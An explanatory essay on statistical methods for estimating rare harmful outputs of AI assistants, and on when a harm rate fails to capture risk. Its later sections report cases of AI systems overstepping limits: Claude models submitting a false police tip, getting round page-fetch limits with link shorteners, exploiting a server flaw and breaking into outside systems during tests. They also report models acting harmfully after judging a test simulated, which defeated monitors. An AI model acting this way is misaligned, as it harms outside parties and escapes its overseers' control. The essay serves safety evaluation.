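Splitting avoids a second model by breaking a rare event into steps. If a reply has to pass through several stages on the way to harm, then

probability of harm = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 given stage 1) × … × P(harm given the last stage)

An output with a probability of one in 100,000 might be reached in five stages, each with a one in ten chance that is easy to estimate. The method copies the replies that reach one stage and continues the copies to see how many reach the next.

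Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this from molecular physics in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The model starts writing N replies, each with a weight of 1/N. At set points the algorithm pauses and groups the unfinished replies that look about equally likely to end up harmful. It copies replies in small groups and drops some from large ones until every group is the same size. The replies in each group then share its total weight equally. The estimate is the total weight of the replies that end up harmful.

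For example, suppose 1% of openings lead to harm 1% of the time and the rest never do, so the rate is one in 10,000. A thousand ordinary replies would contain a harmful one only about a tenth of the time. If the algorithm recognises the ten risky openings and expands them to 500 copies, about five will end in harm, each with a weight of 0.00002. (The five come from at most ten openings, so they are worth less than five independent events.)

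The estimate is right on average even when the groups are poor, because the original model writes every token. In this example, a harmful reply from the group that looked safe has a weight of about 0.002, which is only twice its weight in an ordinary sample and far below the weight of 100 above. Poor groups do make the estimate noisier. Liu and colleagues measured this noise on a small story-writing model that turned one opening into a toxic story about 12.4 times per million. They ran each method 40 times, with a budget of 14,336 samples per run.

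| Method | Average estimate, per million | Standard deviation across runs | Efficiency relative to ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, best groups | 12.9 | 20.0 | 2.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by toxicity so far | 18.6 | 47.9 | 0.4 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 21.4 | 70.0 | 0.2 |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | 16.7 | 37.2 | 0.6 |

(The paper gives no efficiency for the last row; 0.6 comes from applying its formula to the standard deviation.)

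The best version grouped early text by the model's internal activations and later text by its toxicity score. It only halved the number of samples needed, and the error in a single run's estimate would typically have been larger than the rate being estimated. It was also chosen as the best of several variants on this prompt, which makes it look better than it is. The toxicity of the text so far is a poor guide because a story that will turn toxic often begins innocently. The importance sampling result is also a reason for caution, because a method that was 10 to 20 times more efficient than ordinary sampling on one task did worse than ordinary sampling on another.

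On harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, Weighted Ensemble had errors of 14% to 26% in three categories, compared with 31% to 129% for importance sampling. But in two of those categories, 2.6% and 3.8% of replies were harmful, so even without either method, a sample of 1,024 replies would have contained about 27 and 39 harmful ones.

Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm widens. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event six to seven times as common, and reused the old replies. The importance sampling estimate was 58% off because its proposal had concentrated on the original event. The Weighted Ensemble versions that used internal activations were within about 2%. A developer that revises its safety policy could therefore recalculate its estimates from old replies.

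### Following a path between two models

A developer with a less safe version of a model can also blend the two by mixing their scores for each possible next token. Failures become rarer as the original model's share of the mixture rises. Suppose 30% of replies are harmful when the original's share is 40%, 3% when it is 60%, and 0.3% when it is 80%. Each step divides the rate by ten, so extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts 0.03% for the original model alone. Measuring that 0.03% directly to within 50% takes about 51,000 replies, while measuring the 0.3% rate to the same precision takes about 5,100.

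The estimate depends on the line staying straight over the extrapolated part, which no theorem guarantees. In the example of blunt and subtle failures, blending in the less safe model makes only the blunt kind more common, so extrapolating the line would give five in a million and miss the subtle failures, which make up the other half. Sampling more replies would not fix this, whereas importance sampling with the same two models would at least find the subtle failures eventually.

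| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation across prompts | Elicitation probabilities for many prompts | The trend continues beyond the test set | New prompts are riskier than the trend |
| Importance sampling | A proposal and both models' token probabilities | The proposal shows every common kind of failure | Usually too low, occasionally far too high |
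| Weighted Ensemble | The ability to pause and copy unfinished replies | Harm gives early signs | Very noisy estimates |
| Path between models | A less safe version and both models' token scores | The logarithm of the rate follows a straight line | A lasting bias in either direction |

### Checking an estimate when the truth is out of reach

Confirming a rate of one in a billion to within a standard error of 10% takes about 100 billion ordinary replies, so researchers check their methods on easier cases. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary replies per request. At a rate of one in 10,000, a sample that size contains one harmful reply on average, which leaves the reference rate uncertain by a factor of about 200. They also report one estimate of 5 in a trillion, which would take too many replies to check in practice.

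Yang and colleagues chose events whose probability they could calculate another way. To find how often a token appears, they sampled ordinary replies from the model and added up the probability that the token would come next at each position before its first appearance. This estimate is right on average, and every reply contributes to it, even if the token never appears. For the rarest events they tested, the reference had a standard error of about 1%. This shows that the sampling method works, but not that anyone can find a proposal that covers every kind of harmful advice.

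Wu and Hilton ran three very small models on 4.3 billion random inputs and picked output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well different methods could estimate these probabilities from only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling over the inputs did best. A second approach, which needs no example of the failure, splits the activations from each run into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them into 4.3 billion artificial runs. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

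Even 4.3 billion runs are too few to measure the lowest probabilities in that range precisely. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur about four times, so the reference estimate has a relative standard error of 48%.

The choice of score affects which method looks best. For a true probability p and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton's score is

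p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4, and one ten times too low gets 6.7. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and methods that find no failures often return zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the known answers, which a developer without those answers can't do. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates. They used it to compare the recombination method with their own, which applies splitting to the activations. Their method was generally better when the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were about equal. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. For a guardrail, an overestimate may be better than an underestimate, but only if everyone knows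 that the estimate tends to be too high.

A developer can run some checks without knowing the true probability. It can use 100 prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 before using 10,000 to forecast for a million. It can also build two proposals in different ways and compare their estimates. A large gap shows that at least one estimate is wrong, though close agreement proves little if both proposals miss the same failures.

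The judge needs checking as well. In the earlier example, the proposal fails one time in ten, so about 900 of its 1,000 replies are harmless. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, it will flag about one of these. That reply has a weight of about 1.1, because harmless replies are about as likely under both models, while a real failure has a weight of 0.0001. This one mistake raises the estimate from one in 100,000 to about one in 900. A person should therefore read every flagged reply with a large weight, as Pinterest's specialists do with posts.

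### From single prompts to live traffic

A developer can estimate the harmful output rate by averaging elicitation probabilities over a random sample of live prompts, as in replay, but the sample still has to include enough of the risky prompts. For the distribution in the table of riskiest prompts, where the rate is 1.3 per million, estimating the rate to within 50% takes about 12 million prompts with one ordinary reply each. Even if the developer knew every elicitation probability exactly, it would still need about 230,000 prompts.

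As in replay, drawing many replies per prompt increases the total number needed. At 500 replies per prompt, the total would be 115 million. Drawing one reply per prompt from a proposal takes fewer. If the proposal fails 10% of the time on every prompt and raises the probability of every harmful reply to a given prompt by the same factor, about 2.3 million prompts are enough. This cuts the number of replies needed about fivefold on live traffic, compared with 11,000-fold on the single prompt in the earlier example, because the proposal doesn't reduce the chance variation in which prompts appear.

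A developer can reduce the role of that luck by sampling risky prompts more often and reweighting the results. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for benchmark questions, using a few trial runs to learn which kinds of question a model gets wrong. It reports relative standard errors of about 1% at error rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. At the lower rate, ordinary sampling would need 100 million questions for the same precision.

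Estimating how often a deployed assistant produces an output requires prompts from live traffic, which most of this research doesn't use. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to prompts instead of replies, so they need no access to a model's internals. They generate prompts from random numbers and move step by step towards those that produce extremely long or repetitive answers. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated the probability of such answers for models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their estimates varied substantially with the way they generated the prompts, and they warn against using the results to judge how common such answers are in deployment.

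Angell and colleagues also found that small differences in wording often changed a request's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. They had a language model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get round the models' safeguards. For the request with the estimate of 5 in a trillion, the riskiest paraphrase had an estimate of 1.5 in 1,000. When they sampled ordinary replies to the paraphrases with the highest estimates, harmful ones appeared sooner. A test set with one wording per request is therefore a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

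They also used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the other 70%. If F(t) is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ

The predictions were accurate. But the paraphrases were split at random, and if each request's paraphrases were not kept together, nearly every request had some in both parts. In that case, the test shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of the same requests, which is easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

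Angell and colleagues also give a formula for whole conversations, which multiplies the weights from every turn. It needs a simulated user who behaves like a real one, as does replaying whole conversations.

The main danger in comparing two models is using a proposal that suits one better than the other. If the old model's failures are blunt and the new model's are subtle, proposals that target blunt failures will make the new model look safer when its failures are only harder to measure. If ordinary samples contain a few dozen failures, a developer should count those instead. For rarer harms, these estimates are most useful for finding prompts to examine before launch, and for showing that a harm absent from 100,000 test replies may still occur every day.

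## When does a rate stop describing the risk?

A harm rate is a poor guide to risk when a few severe harms outweigh all the others, when a failure can suddenly become common, or when harm occurs in usage that nobody samples. Collecting more of the same data would make the estimate more precise without fixing these problems. For the most severe harms, developers learn more by testing dangerous situations directly, and they reduce the risk more by limiting what the assistant can do.

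### A mild harm and a severe one

Suppose an assistant insults its user once in 10,000 conversations and gives decisive help with a violent attack once in 100 million. If the insult counts as a harm of size 1 and the attack as a harm of size one million, the expected loss from each is its rate multiplied by its size.

| | Insult | Help with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
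| Size | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected number in a million conversations | 100 | 0.01 |
| Expected loss in a million conversations | 100 | 10,000 |

The attacks contribute 100 times as much to the expected loss as the insults. But a sample of a million conversations will contain about 100 insults and has a 99% chance of containing no help with an attack. At 800 million conversations a week, the assistant would help with eight attacks every week.

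An A/B test can therefore make the worse model look better. If a new model halves the insults but doubles the attacks, the expected loss nearly doubles while the harmful output rate falls by about half. A test with 470,000 conversations per arm has an 80% chance of detecting the lower rate.

A severity-weighted metric, which weights each harmful conversation by the size of the harm before averaging, would rank the two models correctly, but it is impractical to measure because its variance grows with the square of that size. Estimating the overall rate of harm to within 50% takes about 154,000 conversations, while estimating the expected loss to within 50% takes about 1.5 billion. A typical sample of a million conversations contains no attacks and gives an expected loss of 0.0001 per conversation, a hundredth of the true figure. By the rule of three, that sample is also consistent with three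 attacks per million, so the expected loss could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 3 per conversation.

A rate stops describing the risk well when harms become severe faster than they become rare. If harms ten times as bad are a hundred times as rare, the mild ones account for most of the expected loss, and an ordinary rate summarises the risk fairly well. If harms ten times as bad are only five times as rare, most of the expected loss comes from harms that have not appeared in any sample.

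The size assigned to each harm is also a value judgement. If the attack counted as much as 10,000 insults instead of a million, the two harms would contribute equally. A team should set these sizes before it sees the results, because afterwards it could choose sizes that favour either model.

### A failure that arrives overnight

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In July 2025, it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had restored instructions that the company no longer used. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X. The team had noticed undesired replies on the morning of July 8, so at least three hours probably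 passed before the shutdown.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had made another change a few days earlier, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Testing each change on its own random group of users, or on stored posts, could have shown how much each one contributed.

An average rate describes risk badly when failures are concentrated in short periods. Suppose an assistant normally gives a harmful reply once in a million conversations, but one faulty update a year raises the rate to 1% for 16 hours. If traffic is even, the yearly average is about 19 per million, and 95% of the year's harm falls within those 16 hours. Even a very large sample from any other day would give an estimate of about one in a million.

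When the risk comes from updates to the assistant, each update counts as one independent observation. If a developer has changed its assistant's instructions 50 times without an accident, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on the share of such changes that are dangerous. Billions of conversations under those 50 versions would not lower that bound.

An update that makes 1% of replies harmful is easy to detect, because 300 test conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful reply. A developer should run a few hundred test conversations after every change to the instructions or the surrounding code, including changes that nobody expects to affect behaviour. The live monitor also needs an alarm on the absolute rate of harmful replies, because if both arms of an experiment run on the same faulty code, both get worse and comparing them may not reveal the problem.

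Grok had failed in a similar way two months before, when it engaged in Holocaust denial after an update on May 14, 2025. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and promised checks to stop anyone changing Grok's instructions without review. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of the US Congress asked what those checks were, and whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs. A review of new edits might not have caught the July fault, because the harmful instructions were old ones that returned through a change in the code.

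### When people share a weakness

Users can also make a failure more common without any change to the model. Suppose a certain way of wording a request gets a harmful reply half the time, but people use it by chance only once in 20 million conversations. It then produces a harmful reply in one conversation in 40 million. If someone posts the wording online and one conversation in 10,000 tries it, the rate rises 2,000-fold to one in 20,000, although the wording still gets a harmful reply half the time. Replaying traffic from before the post would have given the old rate.

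In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok on a large scale to undress others in photographs. The Guardian reported that a doctoral student at Trinity College Dublin collected roughly 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Users also coached one another on how to word these requests. Indicator noted that people exchanged tips on Telegram as well.

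When many users imitate one successful post, their conversations aren't independent. Earlier calculations treated clustering as repeated harm to one user, but here it extends across thousands of accounts, so counting each user once no longer solves the problem.

### Checking the estimate of three million images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated how many sexualised images Grok produced during the episode. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted on X over 11 days, classified them with the help of AI, and scaled the counts up to the full 4.6 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the raw counts used to calculate the intervals.

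| | In the sample of 20,000 | Estimated total | 95% interval from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 (65%) | 3.0 million | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised images of children | 101 (0.5%) | 23,000 | 19,000 to 28,000 |

This is a sound design for a common harm. Because the sample was random, the intervals hold for those 4.6 million images even if a few users requested most of them. They don't apply to the following week, when users and restrictions could both differ.

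The definition matters far more than sampling error. The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find images of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, and people then checked a selection. It estimated that 41% of images, or 1.8 million over nine days, were sexual images of women. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) examined another 20,000 images, from December 25 to January 1, and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women, so roughly 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's figure. CCDH's total also included men and children. The three estimates differ by up to 24 percentage points, while the sampling error in CCDH's estimate is less than one point.

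The count for children is more vulnerable to classifier errors. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other images and nobody checked its flags, about 20 of the 101 flags would be false. It may also have missed some images it should have flagged.

MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) notes that CCDH sampled only images Grok had posted publicly on X. Grok also has a standalone app, and Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found people had used it to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. CCDH's estimate of 23,000 therefore leaves out an unknown number of private images. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* adds that CCDH didn't assess whether the people shown had consented, so its estimate of three million is not a count of nonconsensual images.

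Random sampling was still much better than watching for cases. The detection company Copyleaks, in what it called a conservative estimate, saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on December 31. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH's total works out at 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks' narrower definition accounts for some of the gap, but a count from an observed stream can't be scaled up without knowing what share of the total the stream contains.

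X restricted the feature on January 14, eight days before CCDH published its estimate. A lack of data can't explain why X didn't act sooner, because Grok was posting 20,000 images about every 70 minutes, and labelling a random sample of 100 would typically have shown that more than half were sexualised.

### Traffic that the sample leaves out

Often, nobody can sample an AI assistant's private traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats, the coding tool Codex, OpenAI's own staff, and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models, from their replay study at OpenAI. They covered only the "Thinking" versions of each model, which reason before they answer.

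The overall rate is

covered share × covered rate + missing share × missing rate

Suppose the sample covers 80% of the traffic and finds ten harmful outputs per million conversations there. If the missing 20% has the same rate, the overall rate is ten per million. If the missing 20% is ten times as risky, the overall rate is 28 per million. More sampling from the covered 80% cannot distinguish these cases. But a sample of just 100,000 conversations from the missing 20%, with no harmful outputs, would put its rate below 30 per million, so it could add at most six per million to the total.

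Rates of harmful outputs may well differ in the missing traffic. People may use temporary chats for subjects too private to leave in their history. Companies that build on the API write their own instructions for the model, and their customers may not know which model they are talking to. Attached files can contain medical records or text that hijacks an agent.

Where privacy promises and contracts allow, a developer can run an automated judge on conversations that nobody may read and keep only the counts. Those counts need correcting for the judge's errors, but people can't check the flags without reading the conversations. Users could volunteer their conversations, but those with something painful to hide are unlikely to do so. If neither option is possible, the developer should publish the share of traffic its rate covers, so readers can work out how much the rest could matter.

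### Harm that shows up later or elsewhere

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The company found the submission on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police had not known about the tip because their website had marked it as spam and no investigator received it.

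An A/B test on customers could not have found this failure, because it happened in an internal test. A judge that reads only an assistant's final message might also have missed it, because the harm came from an action. For agents, the judge needs to see every form the agent submits and every command it runs, and the team may have to ask outsiders what happened next.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, some on websites run by US government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on fetching pages. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact. That judgement doesn't cover cases it hasn't identified, and the Philadelphia tip shows that the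 affected organisation may not notice one.

Some more serious incidents took even longer to detect. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. One incident from January came to light only in August, because the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had left out the set that contained it. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but even if they were typical, the result would be consistent with the scan catching only 47% of such cases.

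Harm from a chatbot may appear weeks after the conversation that caused it. Suppose the delay averages eight weeks, with a constant chance of the harm appearing each week until it does. A four-week test with evenly spread conversations would record only 21% of the harm. The comparison between arms could still be fair if the delay is the same in both, but it would need almost five times as many conversations as if all harm appeared immediately. If the harm requires months of use, as dependence might, the test would miss it entirely.

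The standard remedy is a holdback, in which the developer launches the new model but keeps a small random group of users on the old one for several months. A holdback helps only if the developer can measure the outcome. Users who are in hospital or have quit the product produce no conversations to label, so the developer should also compare how many users in each group become inactive and survey a sample of those who do.

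### When harm crosses between the arms

An A/B test assumes that the version one user receives doesn't affect anyone in the other arm. A fake nude image breaks this assumption because the person it depicts may be in either arm or may never have used the assistant. A public reply from Grok also breaks it, because anyone on X can read the reply.

Suppose the new model causes 20 harms per million conversations and the old one causes 10, and every victim is another user picked at random. If the two arms are the same size, each model's victims will split evenly between them. A team that counts harms by the victim's arm will then find 15 harms per million conversations in each and conclude that the models are equally safe. If the new model has only 1% of the traffic, 99% of its victims will be in the old model's arm.

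The solution is to assign each harm to the arm that produced the reply. That works when the team labels the replies themselves, but complaints from victims seldom identify the conversation that caused the harm. The team can instead randomise whole schools, companies or regions, so that most of the harm stays within one arm, but this makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 users in each group and an intra-cluster correlation of only 0.001, the variance roughly doubles.

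Attackers can bias the comparison between the two arms. If people in the treatment arm find and share a prompt that also elicits harmful outputs from the old model, harm rises in both arms, and the difference between them understates the harm that introducing the new model caused. An attacker can also open new accounts until one is assigned to the arm whose model is easier to exploit. That arm then contains more attackers than the other, which undoes the randomisation. Restricting the experiment to accounts that existed before it began prevents this.

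### The older argument from software reliability

Engineers had to assess very rare failures long before AI assistants existed. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing can't establish the low failure rates required of life-critical software. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be about as rare as one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli also found that models that extrapolate the decline in failures as engineers fix bugs would still need an excessive amount of testing.

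Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related Bayesian argument the same year. Suppose that before testing, every failure rate λ seems equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−λt), and the chance of surviving another t hours is

∫ t e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

A thousand hours without a failure give only an even chance of another thousand without one. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". Ladkin (2005) recommended giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate.

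*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it does no worse, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

Assistants don't have that shortage of exposure. At 800 million conversations a week, ChatGPT would have three billion in under four weeks. But those conversations happen after release, when the harm is already happening, and a judge would have to label them all with very few mistakes. The developer may also change the model or its instructions before the count is complete. Reliability testing also assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones, which is less likely for an assistant than for an aircraft in bad weather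 because people deliberately look for an assistant's weak points. The older argument therefore applies at least as strongly to assistants, though for somewhat different reasons.

### Do the replies to that argument work for assistants?

One reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Suppose experience with similar models makes a developer 90% confident that a catastrophic failure occurs at most once in a billion conversations, and leaves a 10% chance that the rate is one in a million. A clean sample of a million conversations lowers that 10% to about 4%, and a clean sample of five million lowers it to less than 0.1%. Both samples are far smaller than the three billion conversations needed without prior knowledge.

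The smaller sample is enough only if the calculation leaves out intermediate rates. If there is a 10% chance that the harmful-output rate is one in 100 million, a million conversations without a harmful output lower that chance only to 9.9%. Experience with earlier models is also weaker evidence than a long record for unchanged software, since Grok's behaviour changed overnight when its instructions changed. Prior evidence is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it shouldn't be used to certify a new model.

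Design arguments are stronger when they concern what the assistant can do. An agent with no internet connection can't submit a false tip to the police, whatever its harm rate. Before publishing its October report, Anthropic switched off internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring works. The four break-ins show that such an argument holds only if someone checks that the barrier exists. An engineer can test this directly before every run, unlike a rate of one in a billion.

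Layers of language models provide weaker protection than their separate failure rates suggest. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 conversations and a filter misses one harmful reply in 100, a harmful reply gets through once in ten million conversations, provided the two fail independently. If the filter always misses one particular kind that makes up a tenth of the harmful replies, a harmful reply gets through at least once in a million conversations. Butler and Finelli objected to the same assumption of independence in systems that run several separately written programs. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the break-ins, for example, those that read the model's reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

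As the example of insults and attacks shows, severity weighting still requires data, but it shows where more data is most needed. After a million conversations without an attack, the upper limit on the expected loss from attacks is still about 30,000 times the loss from insults. The next month of work should therefore go to attacks, even if the dashboard shows only insults.

Targeted stress tests carry over best. They create the dangerous situation on purpose and measure how often the model fails in it. The harm rate also depends on how often the situation arises, so it can be far lower than the measured failure rate. The break-ins show how large this gap can be, as they involved seven test runs, six of them in the first set of transcripts that Anthropic searched.

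| Where Anthropic looked | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in the wide scan | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Cybersecurity tests where Claude might have reached the internet | 6 of 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| A simulated repeat of the situation, with Claude Mythos 5 | Share of runs | About 80% |

The rate of one in 69 million mostly reflects how rarely anyone misconfigured a test, so it would be dangerous to rely on if misconfiguration became common. In the simulated repeat, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time. A dozen runs per model would usually reveal a gap as large as the one between 80% and 30%, whereas an A/B test on ordinary traffic would probably contain no such situation.

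Those percentages may not hold outside the simulation. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Stress tests also cover only situations that somebody has thought of. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that was unsolvable within its permitted scope and also mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

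For deliberate misuse, the effort an attacker needs is a better unit than the conversation. If skilled testers spend 400 hours trying to get instructions for a weapon and fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one success per 130 hours of work. That bound doesn't change when the number of ordinary users doubles. It applies only to attackers with similar skill and tools, so testers should repeat the exercise when better attack methods appear, even if the assistant hasn't changed.
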